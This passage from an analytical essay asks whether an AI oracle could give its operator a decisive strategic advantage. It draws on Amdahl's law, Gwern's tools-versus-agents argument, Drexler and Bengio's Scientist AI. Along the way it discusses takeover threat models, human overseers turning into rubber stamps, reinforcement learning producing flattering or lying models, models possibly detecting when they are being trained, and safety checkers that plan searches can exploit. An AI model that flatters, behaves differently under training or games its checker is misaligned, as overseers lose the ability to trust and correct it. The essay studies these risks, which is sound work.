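| A | 10 | 2 or 8 days, equally likely |
| B | 10 | 8 days |
| C | 4 | 2 days |

The best policy is to start with A, then do B if A took two days and C if it took eight. This earns 20 or 14, an average of 17. The best fixed order is A then B, which earns 20 or 10, an average of 15. The adaptivity gap is 17/15, so the official loses about an eighth by not adjusting. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák proved that the gap in this problem is never more than four, no matter how many jobs there are or how uncertain their lengths are.

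In other problems the gap has no limit. Goemans and Vondrák, in *Stochastic Covering and Adaptivity* (2006), studied how to collect a complete set of items from sources with uncertain contents, and proved that the gap can grow in proportion to the size of the set. Suppose a factory needs 100 different parts. One mixed crate contains 99 of them, but nobody knows which is missing until the crate arrives. Another 100 crates each contain a different, known part. A buyer who can look inside the mixed crate before ordering more needs only two crates. If the buyer has to fix the order in advance, the best plan is to take the mixed crate first and then single parts until the missing one turns up, which takes 51.5 crates on average. With a million parts, the first buyer still needs two crates, while the second needs about half a million on average.

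But the careful buyer looks only once, so an operator who consulted an oracle twice, before ordering and after opening the crate, would do as well as any agent. A very large adaptivity gap therefore doesn't mean that the operator needs to consult the oracle quickly, or even many times.

The bound of four is also less reassuring to an operator than it sounds, because a state that gets a quarter as much done as its rival could easily lose. The proof assumes that the length of each job is random, but a rival who found out the order of the jobs could make the next one take longer.

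### Where on Ngo's list the trouble starts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to the original post with a different challenge. The post had argued that most plans that would really cure cancer involve acquiring power and resources, often in ways that are bad for people. Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
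- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task. Ngo said it clearly fails for chess, since people have built chess programs that beat grandmasters without doing anything sinister. He guessed it also fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis, but granted that it works for taking over the galaxy. This leaves open where between these tasks the danger begins, and why it begins there.

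One person answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while a billion-dollar company is hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why the danger shouldn't start with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Nobody offered a threshold, though another commenter said that a company selling a real product against strong competitors should definitely be above it, because an AI that can outwit competitors is close to one that can outwit people in general.

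Ngo was asking about the AI's own behaviour, but his list also shows that a harder task can be easier to plan in advance. Chess is the easiest task on it for a computer, yet nobody can write out a winning game beforehand, because the right moves depend on the opponent's. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is far harder, but a correct proof would be a fixed sequence of steps that works every time, because prime numbers don't respond to anything a mathematician does.

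In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said it might well be possible to build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent, with a simple outer program directing its search. If anyone could show him a way to save the world just by printing out a machine-readable proof, he said, he would switch to working on that immediately, but he knew of none. He thought science was much harder to separate from agency, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and designs experiments to test them. Experiments also made Soares's plan branch.

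### The Riemann hypothesis falls

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

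The proof took more than one question and answer. Claude had already worked on the problem that summer in a long closed loop, which Anthropic described in August. An employee who was not a mathematician told a research version of the model to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of itself. They ran 2,400 commands, compared their ideas with known values thousands of times and checked one another's work. The employee mostly sent encouragement. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie where the hypothesis places them. Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

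A human expert contributed much more to the full proof. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to a summary in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

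Claude must have run the proof checker many times. Lean rejects any file that contains a false step, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without an error. It is less certain how much the checker helped Claude find the ideas, rather than write them out correctly.

This history partly supports Soares. In August Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques behind Claude's first result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the successful work starts on 6 October, with a related result that OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November. No one could have written down the route in the summer, even though the mathematical problem didn't change.

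But an operator wouldn't have had to take part in most of those turns. A computer can check a proof without waiting for a supplier, a patient or a foreign minister, so a loop that runs for weeks can still end in a single answer. An oracle with a proof checker inside its box could work the same way, and its operator wouldn't have to understand the result. According to Torres, written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians accept it because it passed the checkers. An operator who received a political plan of that length would have no such checker.

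In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said the methods should extend to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, an oracle could do a lot of an operator's planning in advance, such as designing a chip that a simulator can test. The oracle couldn't test how a rival government would respond to an ultimatum, because a simulation of that government would only be as good as the oracle's prediction of what the people in it would do.

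The proof is weaker evidence on Ngo's question. He was right that an AI could help to solve the Riemann hypothesis without trying to take over anything. However, he had hoped that the first AI to do this kind of task would not be very agentic, and Claude worked as an agent. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that superhuman research has arrived before broad real-world autonomy, and that this order is lucky for safety. A commenter asked how research was supposed to differ from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of a robot body. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A takeover is a much larger task than a wedding,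 but both depend on what other people decide to do.

### How far ahead AI can see

The proof surprised most forecasters. Shortly before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the hypothesis would be solved in about 2035. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of 2026. One such miss doesn't prove much, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Claude did worse when asked about a 40-day window, putting the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent and calling anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz says its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because a proof had already been found.

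Professional forecasters clearly outperformed the best bots in spring 2025, but AI may eventually predict events over a few months as well as they do. Even the best human forecasters are often wrong, and they usually answer questions someone else chose. An oracle writing a long plan would also have to think of the questions, and predict how the world would react to a plan nobody had tried.

We can estimate how much better forecasting would help. Suppose that a plan fails as soon as the oracle mispredicts one step, and that each step is equally predictable and independent of the others. The plan then has at least an even chance of staying on track for this many steps:

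| Chance of predicting each step correctly | Steps with at least an even chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 68 |
| 99.9% | 692 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the plan. This is a much larger gain than the single week the oracle got from five times as much memory. But it only helps if more intelligence can remove the remaining errors.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks many plans cannot be written far enough in advance. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner 2026) starts with the problem of missing information. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done such a thing before. Brenner expects a system trained on historical data to make the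 same mistake. This is his weakest point, since a good forecaster can give an unprecedented event a reasonable probability, and an oracle could have recommended sending a plane. But the oracle would then have had to wait for the photographs before finishing the plan.

His stronger argument is that rivals adapt. Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they go because tiny measurement errors grow, but as Brenner puts it, carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain. Governments, by contrast, watch one another and adjust, and they will also have AI systems of their own. If two states have equally good oracles, each may be trying to predict the other's plan when that plan depends on what the other expects it to do. A better oracle on one side doesn't help much if the other side gets one as well.

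An operator far enough ahead can avoid some of this by choosing steps that work whatever the rivals do, like the government that buys the only refinery. An operator with a smaller lead has to keep consulting the oracle. If they report back after every step, one wrong prediction doesn't ruin the rest of the plan, because the oracle can plan again from what actually happened. A rival then has only the time between answers to do something the operator can't undo.

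## The case that agents win because people are slow

An operator who has to wait a day between an oracle's answers gives rivals a day to respond, and a rival whose AI acts without waiting for people can do a lot in that time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people who rely on tools will therefore lose to people who use agents. By a tool he means any AI that only supplies information while people approve and carry out every action, so his argument covers oracles too. He thinks agents will act better, because no person slows them down, and think better, because they can choose their own data, experiments and computation.

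### What one slow step costs

The first half of this argument relies on a rule from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl of IBM (1967) was sceptical of plans to speed up computers by using many processors side by side. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in a typical job were housekeeping, such as managing data, which a computer had to do one step at a time. He thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The machine would then run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors they added for the rest of the work.

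Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the law named after him is easy to derive. Let people do a fraction h of a job that takes one unit of time, and let an AI do the rest s times as fast as before. The people's part still takes h, and the rest now takes (1 − h)/s, so

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The people's share of the work, h, takes the same time however fast the AI becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. If people do half the work (h = 0.5), even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the job. If they do a tenth (h = 0.1) and the AI is 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.

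| People's share of the original work | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An operator in the middle row with a tenfold AI can reach a 9.2-fold overall speedup either by getting an AI ten times faster than its current one or by cutting people's share to a tenth. The second may be much easier.

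In Gwern's example of a trading firm, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so the firm can at most double its speed unless it removes the overseer or speeds them up. He adds that the gain from replacing people grows as the AI improves, which follows from the formula. If people do a tenth of the work and the AI is twice as fast as they are, giving it their part as well raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2. If the AI is 100 times as fast, the speed-up rises from 9.2 to 100. With a gain that large, an owner might accept an AI that does the people's part noticeably worse than they did.

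However, Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, and an operator who can't approve answers any faster can ask for more in each one. Engineers might spend one hour of a ten-hour day reviewing a design that a computer tests for the other nine. A computer 100 times as fast could finish the same tests in about five and a half minutes, or it could run for the full nine hours and do testing that would have taken the original computer 900 hours. The engineers would still approve one design a day, but each would be much better tested. This helps someone designing a weapon or a factory, but not someone who needs to answer a rival's move within the hour.

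### How long a lead lasts

A slow operator with no competitors only has to be patient, but a faster competitor steadily reduces any head start. Suppose a leader using an oracle does three months of ordinary work per month, and a rival using agents does ten. If the leader starts 12 months of ordinary work ahead, the rival gains seven of them each month and catches up in less than two months.

time to catch up = 12 / (10 − 3) ≈ 1.7 months

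These speeds are illustrative, not measurements from AI research. Under Amdahl's law, a very fast AI would produce them if people still did a third of the leader's work and a tenth of the rival's, so the rival can still employ many people.

The leader does about five months of ordinary work in 1.7 months. A leader less than five months of ordinary work away from a decisive strategic advantage would still get there first.

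The leader could also switch to agents when it noticed the rival. If it switched after one month, its lead would have shrunk to five months of work, and would shrink no further if both sides then worked at the same speed. But the leader would then have relied on an oracle only while nobody was threatening to overtake it. Anyone who hopes that caution will keep a leading lab or government from using agents has to explain why it would stay cautious once that threat appeared.

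### Races that last microseconds

Traders have competed on speed for decades, and economists have measured what it is worth to them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, examined 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, but these messages also included orders that arrived too late, so the economists could see who lost each race as well as who won.

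A change in the price of a futures contract in Chicago can briefly leave offers to buy or sell related shares elsewhere out of date. Some firms then race to accept the old offers before the firms that made them can withdraw them. Shares in each of Britain's hundred largest listed companies had an average of 537 races like this a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Someone who had to read an oracle's advice before placing each order would lose essentially every race.

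The races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those hundred shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. Extrapolating from these results, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year in total, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races in London.

Five billion dollars a year is a lot of money for six firms, but it wouldn't let any of them dominate the world. Governments spend more than $2 trillion a year on their armed forces, at least 400 times as much. Christiano roughly estimates that outcompeting everyone else would take the equivalent of $10 trillion of ordinary work, which a firm would need 2,000 years to earn even if it won every race. The $5 billion leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, but even a total ten times larger would be far too small.

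The prize also exists only because exchanges handle orders one at a time in order of arrival. If an exchange processed orders in frequent batches, arriving a few microseconds early would be worth almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut the trading costs investors pay to market makers by 17 per cent. Regulators can take away much of the advantage of speed in a market by requiring batches. Nobody can impose a similar rule on two states at war, so we can't use the trading figures to estimate how much speed would matter there.

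Removing people can also lead to large losses. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm of that kind could stay profitable with many people in the loop to notice what was going wrong. Other firms can keep trading after one fails like this, but a group trying to take over the world might not survive its first mistake of that size.

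### Whether agents also think better

Gwern considers his second argument more important. He argues that even if you only want answers, a system that can choose actions will learn to give better answers.

Suppose you are looking for the temperature at which an alloy cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If you have to choose all your tests in advance, you need 999, one at each whole degree, to be sure of finding it to within a degree. If you can choose each test after seeing the last result, you can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten tests. Researchers call this active learning. Gwern's own example is a program that learns to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. Another photograph of a dog would teach it very little, so a program that can request cats will improve faster than one that has to take whatever comes next.

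He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, software can choose which examples to use and how large an adjustment to make after each one. Other software can design the network itself. At the outermost level, an agent can run experiments in the world. A data set of random robot-arm movements might not contain one successful grip, so a program that only studied the data would have nothing to copy. A robot that can try its best guess, measure how close it came and try again will eventually pick something up.

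Only the last of these levels requires anything outside the computer. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became as good as a professional by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. All that practice took place inside a computer, and the finished program could recommend moves to a person at the board. Similarly, an operator could do the ten alloy tests by hand, asking the oracle after each one where to test next. The operator would need no more tests than a robot would, but would take longer to do them.

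Gwern's second argument is therefore strong against the proposal he was criticising, which was to train AI only on fixed data and never let it learn from the results of its actions. It is much weaker against an oracle that its makers trained by any method they chose and then restricted to answering questions. That oracle would be at a disadvantage mainly in skills it could learn only through live practice. An operator who reports results by hand for 95 turns a day would need about 150 working days to give it the experience a program could collect in one.

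One of Gwern's cases falls in between. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation, and a lead author called the result the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The system still only made suggestions, but it made better ones after learning from what people did with them. An oracle's makers could train it the same way if enough people followed its advice and reported the results.

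Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thinks that tools and agents will specialise. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, a blog post from 2023, he compares a language model to a forklift truck. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram frame, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift, and the forklift has no aims. He argues that a person or an agent can similarly use the intelligence of a model that only predicts text. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind an agent built on GPT-4 would go into predicting text, and that only a small amount of further training and instructions would make it an agent.

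His reason is that developers can't make trillions of small adjustments to a model if it has to act in the world and wait for a result before each one. At one second per result, 3.6 trillion adjustments made one after another would take about 114,000 years. Predicting text from a stored collection doesn't require that wait.

That 99.9 per cent is now out of date. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months its gains came from work done after the prediction stage, mainly from using more computation for reinforcement learning. This supports Gwern's view that learning from actions makes models cleverer. But much of this training can use tasks that a computer sets and marks, such as mathematics and programming, so Barak's point about waiting for the world still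 holds.

Barak expects there to be agents that trade shares and write code, and he doesn't claim that people could get the same economic benefits from tools alone. He concludes from the comparison that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that many other agents share, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominant actor. If he is right, an operator may find it hard to get a decisive advantage from either kind of system, because rivals can use the same model.

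### A short proof and its assumptions

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. Everything a tool can do is also open to an agent, which can simply give its answer and take no other action. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can behave exactly like the tool and do equally well. Where acting does help, it can do better. In symbols, if T is the set of strategies open to the tool and A is the set open to the agent, then T is part of A, and

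best result in A ≥ best result in T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategies, and an agent has to find its best strategy first. Gwern says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. An agent that has managed a bank through only one financial crisis may not have learned that it should leave a particular decision to the directors in a crisis. A tool can't make that mistake, because the directors take every decision.

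The agent must also have time to make up what it loses while exploring, as Gwern acknowledges. For example, an agent that earns $1 million a day less than a tool during 50 days of experiments, and $2 million a day more afterward, catches up on day 75. A shop or a trading firm can probably wait that long. A government that gets only one chance to issue an ultimatum can't practice first, so its best choice may be a system that has never tried to act.

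A further assumption is that the owner loses nothing by giving up control. "Best" has to mean best for the owner, but the agent picks the strategy that scores highest by its own measure. If that measure differs from the owner's, giving the agent more strategies to choose from can make the owner worse off.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies a similar problem in firms, comparing a boss who asks a better-informed subordinate for advice with one who lets the subordinate decide. A subordinate with slightly different aims has a reason to slant the advice, and a boss who knows this can't make full use of it. Letting the subordinate decide is therefore better for the boss unless their aims differ too much relative to the boss's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off than handing over the decision completely, unless the conflict is extreme.

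On the whole this supports Gwern, since it suggests that losing some control is often worth it. But the boss in Dessein's model gains from delegating because the subordinate's advice was slanted. An oracle without goals has no reason to slant its advice, so an operator who replaces it with an agent gains only time. And people who worry about powerful AI often have an extreme conflict in mind, which is the case in which the veto is worth keeping.

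### Keeping people out of the loop but in charge

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) disputes the idea that human oversight has to slow anything down much. He distinguishes three ways people can be involved in AI research. They can participate by doing some of the steps themselves, guide it by setting objectives and judging the results, or monitor it by watching and stepping in if something looks dangerous. Only participation puts people inside the loop, where the next step has to wait for them.

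In terms of Amdahl's law, Drexler wants to reduce h while keeping people involved. The engineers who spend an hour a day reviewing designs could do so while the computer works on the next one. The computer would never wait for them, so the limit of 1/h would no longer apply. But if the research ran 100 times as fast, engineers who used to read everything would have time for only one page in a hundred, and Drexler expects them to rely on other AI systems to choose it. By the time they objected to a design, the computer would already have built on it. This may not matter much in basic research, because a new training method doesn't affect anyone until somebody uses it. Drexler limits his argument to basic research for that reason, and expects many practical applications to need extensive human involvement.

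Drexler separates tactics from strategy in real-world decisions. Computers already beat people at steering missiles and trading shares, and he expects competition to hand more such tactical tasks to them. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. Drexler also argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead, and a leader short of time could quickly choose one. He thinks events will rarely require a completely new strategy faster than a person could choose one.

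*Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of his report, is less confident that people will stay involved. It cites a market crash in which regulators said trading programs running without human supervision were "clearly a contributing factor", though others credit the same programs with the quick recovery. The reviewer worries that competition could push people, especially in the armed forces, into using unsafe systems. Gwern describes how human oversight can weaken without anyone deciding that it should. The US Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was turning the overseers into rubber stamps. Drexler could reply that both cases are tactical, but if two armies' automated defences start firing at each other, their governments may be at war before anyone has looked at a list of options.

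Drexler gives a good reason to think that people could stay in charge of a very fast organisation. Even if he is right, the leaders he describes choose the strategy and leave the fast parts to automated systems. Their organisation would therefore use a lot of automated systems that act, not only an oracle.

### Better is not the same as necessary

Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. For instance, he thinks most of us would rather be driven to our destination than be given good directions and have to drive ourselves. He allows that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the shift to agents, but says the pressure to make it will always be there. This is a convincing prediction about what people will buy. It doesn't show that an oracle couldn't give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, since people could prefer agents even if oracles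 were capable enough for that.

Suppose that gaining a decisive strategic advantage takes 30 months of ordinary work. At the speeds in the race above, an operator with an oracle would need ten months and an operator with agents would need three. Either would succeed if nobody else were trying. If they start at the same time, the operator with the oracle loses, but only because the other has agents. An oracle would be insufficient regardless of what anyone else does only if some essential step has its own time limit that people are too slow to meet, such as a trade that must be made in the few microseconds before a price changes.

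So a lot depends on whether rivals will have agents, which is partly up to governments. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that competition from agents wouldn't make a safe oracle pointless, assuming somebody could build one. If the oracle wasn't clever enough, its owners could ask it how to build a better one. No matter how capable a safe AI was, someone would always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so the world would have to agree to stop somewhere. Stopping at oracles seemed easiest to him, because turning one into an agent would take at least some technical work, and because inspectors could check compliance with a simple rule such as "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". He also suggested, with some distaste for the argument, that oracles might only need to last until people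 had better ideas.

His first reason doesn't address Gwern's point about speed. A better oracle raises s, the speed of the AI's part, but the limit of 1/h stays the same unless the oracle finds plans that leave people less to do. The technical barrier also looks lower now that a programmer can connect a model to a query loop in an afternoon. One commenter argued that a government or company that had gained from each upgrade would insist that the next one was still within the rules, particularly if its restraint would benefit a competitor. Byrnes accepted that his comparison was irrelevant if neither kind of agreement could work. In 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

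Such an agreement would protect an oracle's operator from rivals with agents, but it would also raise the reward for cheating. While the other states kept to three months of work per month, a state that secretly used agents could do ten, and it might overtake them before they found out.

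## The case that an AI without goals stays short of takeover

An agreement to build only oracles would protect nobody if an oracle could dominate the world through its answers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks developers can prevent this by building an AI with no goals about the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world rather than change it. Such a system might be able to describe in detail how to take over the world, but they argue it would have no tendency to do so.

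### Theories and probabilities

The design has two parts. A world model takes observations and produces theories of cause and effect that might explain them. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and gives the probability that the answer is true. It averages over all the theories, and the weight of each one depends on how short it is and how well it fits the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

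Suppose two equally long theories explain a factory's records equally well, but only one implies that opening a certain valve will cause an explosion. An ordinary neural network might settle on either theory and give a confident answer, whereas Scientist AI should report a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

The proposed AI should also separate what people say from what is true. If its training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should record only that somebody wrote this, and estimate separately whether the claim is correct. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue text as a person would, and Bengio and his co-authors worry that it also learns people's goals.

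"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting. A person who is completely paralysed may have intelligence and goals but can't act on them. Scientist AI, the system the paper proposes, would be highly intelligent but would have no goals and few means of acting, since it can only output probabilities. The paper defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs by what they probably show has none, unless its makers give one category extra weight.

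Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why an AI built without goals shouldn't develop them. It trains on a fixed collection of data, so it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, not the world. Each question has a single correct probability, so the system isn't free to choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one to the next. Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than the same theory without one and would therefore get less weight, with ten extra bits reducing it by a factor of 1,024.

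The last two reasons are weaker than the others. An operator can supply the missing memory by including a record of earlier exchanges in each question, as a query loop does. The penalty for length applies to the theories, but the answers come from a neural network that only approximates the average over them, and the network could depart from that average in ways that no theory describes.

### What training selects for

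The central argument is that training an oracle of this kind favours true outputs, whatever the reader then does with them, whereas training an agent favours outputs that bring about some result.

Suppose a town's engineers ask an AI how likely the dam above them is to fail this winter, and they will drain the reservoir if the answer is 10 per cent or more. The evidence supports a figure of 4 per cent, and a system trained for truth gives that answer. A second system, rewarded in training whenever a winter passed without a dam failing, answers 15 per cent, so the engineers drain the reservoir and the dam holds. Preventing dam failures is a good goal, but the engineers have learned nothing about how safe their dam is, and they have served the system's goal without choosing to.

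Both systems may know exactly how the engineers will react. The argument depends on that knowledge not influencing the oracle's choice of answer. It doesn't require keeping the oracle ignorant of people, which would be hard with a system clever enough to be useful.

Most current models have had some training of the second kind, reinforcement learning. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that it makes a model more likely to behave in ways that raters approve of, and that the trained model goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. Flattery is a familiar result, because people often rate an answer they like above a true one.

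To take over the world through its answers, an oracle would have to mislead people many times, always in directions that served the same end. Nothing in training for truth rewards that pattern. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem about the part of Scientist AI that gives probabilities, which they call the Predictor. Their main condition is that training must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking whose forecasts turned out better after release. The theorem then says

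chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly generated ones with similar training scores, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

To show why R might be tiny, they imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. If severely harming a user took 100 risky replies, the chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the Predictor passed 10,000 replies it should have stopped. If one Predictor in a hundred made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

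But a network's errors are rarely independent. A Predictor might make all 10,000 errors because it had wrongly learned that slow persuasion is harmless, and the share of such Predictors could be close to one in a hundred. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues have only an informal argument that R is small. They also say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

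They also offer a formal definition of having no stake in the outcome. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and each forecast of its next move shifts the odds a little. A Predictor that meets the definition can't steer the marker from both sides towards a point five steps to the right, because it would have to treat the point five steps to the left the same way. It could still steer the marker back to the middle, which has no mirror image. They leave open how many real outcomes have the mirror image that the definition requires.

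### From checking agents to becoming one

Bengio expects companies to build agents whatever he recommends, so he wants Scientist AI to check them. An agent proposes an action, and Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would break any plausible reading of a safety rule. If the probability is too high, the action doesn't go ahead. For example, an agent running a power grid might propose cutting off a district for ten minutes, under a rule against endangering patients. "Patients" could mean only people in hospital, or it could include people on ventilators at home. The check considers both readings, so the agent can't get the action approved by choosing the narrower one. Bengio and his co-authors add that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent.

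A check of this kind takes much less time than a person's approval. A two-second check would only lengthen each cycle of the query loop from two seconds to four.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in April 2026, Bengio said Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than he had made it sound. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, but companies and their customers want agents. He now plans to build an agent out of the predictor by asking it, for each possible action, how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and to respect a safety goal. A government trying to secure its supply of a metal might get these answers:

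| Possible action | Chance of securing the supply | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from the nearest mine | 60% | 0.1% |
| Buy the only refinery | 85% | 0.5% |
| Bribe the mining minister | 95% | 20% |

If the government accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, a query loop programmed with that limit will choose the refinery. The goal is in the loop's code, where anyone with access can read it, and the predictor still has no goal.

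Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could give such an agent the same guarantees. The theory paper published that July covers only the Predictor and leaves agents built on it for later work. It also warns that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer the world. Gwern thinks this kind of learning is a large part of what makes agents capable. Bengio and his co-authors would instead add new observations to a later training run as ordinary data, which is slower and might produce a less skilful agent.

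His revision also removes one of two safeguards. The 2025 design limited both the AI's goals and its means of acting, so if one safeguard failed, the other might hold. An agent built on the predictor can act as fast as any other agent, and only the lack of hidden goals would keep it from trying to take over.

So far this is mostly theory. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a version as large as the leading models would cost billions. In July LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and test core components using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The theory paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

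LawZero also lists a non-technical overview, in which one component proposes ideas and a neutral one judges them, and an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could tell when it is being trained. This would be a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by its behavior in training. The experiment doesn't test Scientist AI itself.

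### The search for a good answer

Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from finding the answer, no matter who acts on it. To find a plan that would win a war, a system has to search a vast number of possibilities for the few that would overcome every obstacle, including people. A search that powerful will find ways around people whether or not the system has any preferences about the war.

Bengio answers that the purpose of the search matters. Scientist AI also searches a great deal, but it looks for theories that fit existing records, and finding a better explanation of last year's harvest doesn't require overcoming anyone's opposition. This is a good reply for questions like the one about the dam. It is less convincing once somebody uses the probabilities to rank plans, because the whole system is then searching for a way to bring about an outcome, even if the AI reports every probability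 honestly.

Suppose a program submits a million plans to the predictor, and only one of them would work. The predictor correctly approves that one, but also wrongly approves one in every 10,000 of the others. Although it misjudges so few plans, about 100 of the 101 it approves will fail. Similarly, a program that searches for plans a safety checker will pass may find harmful ones that the checker misjudges.

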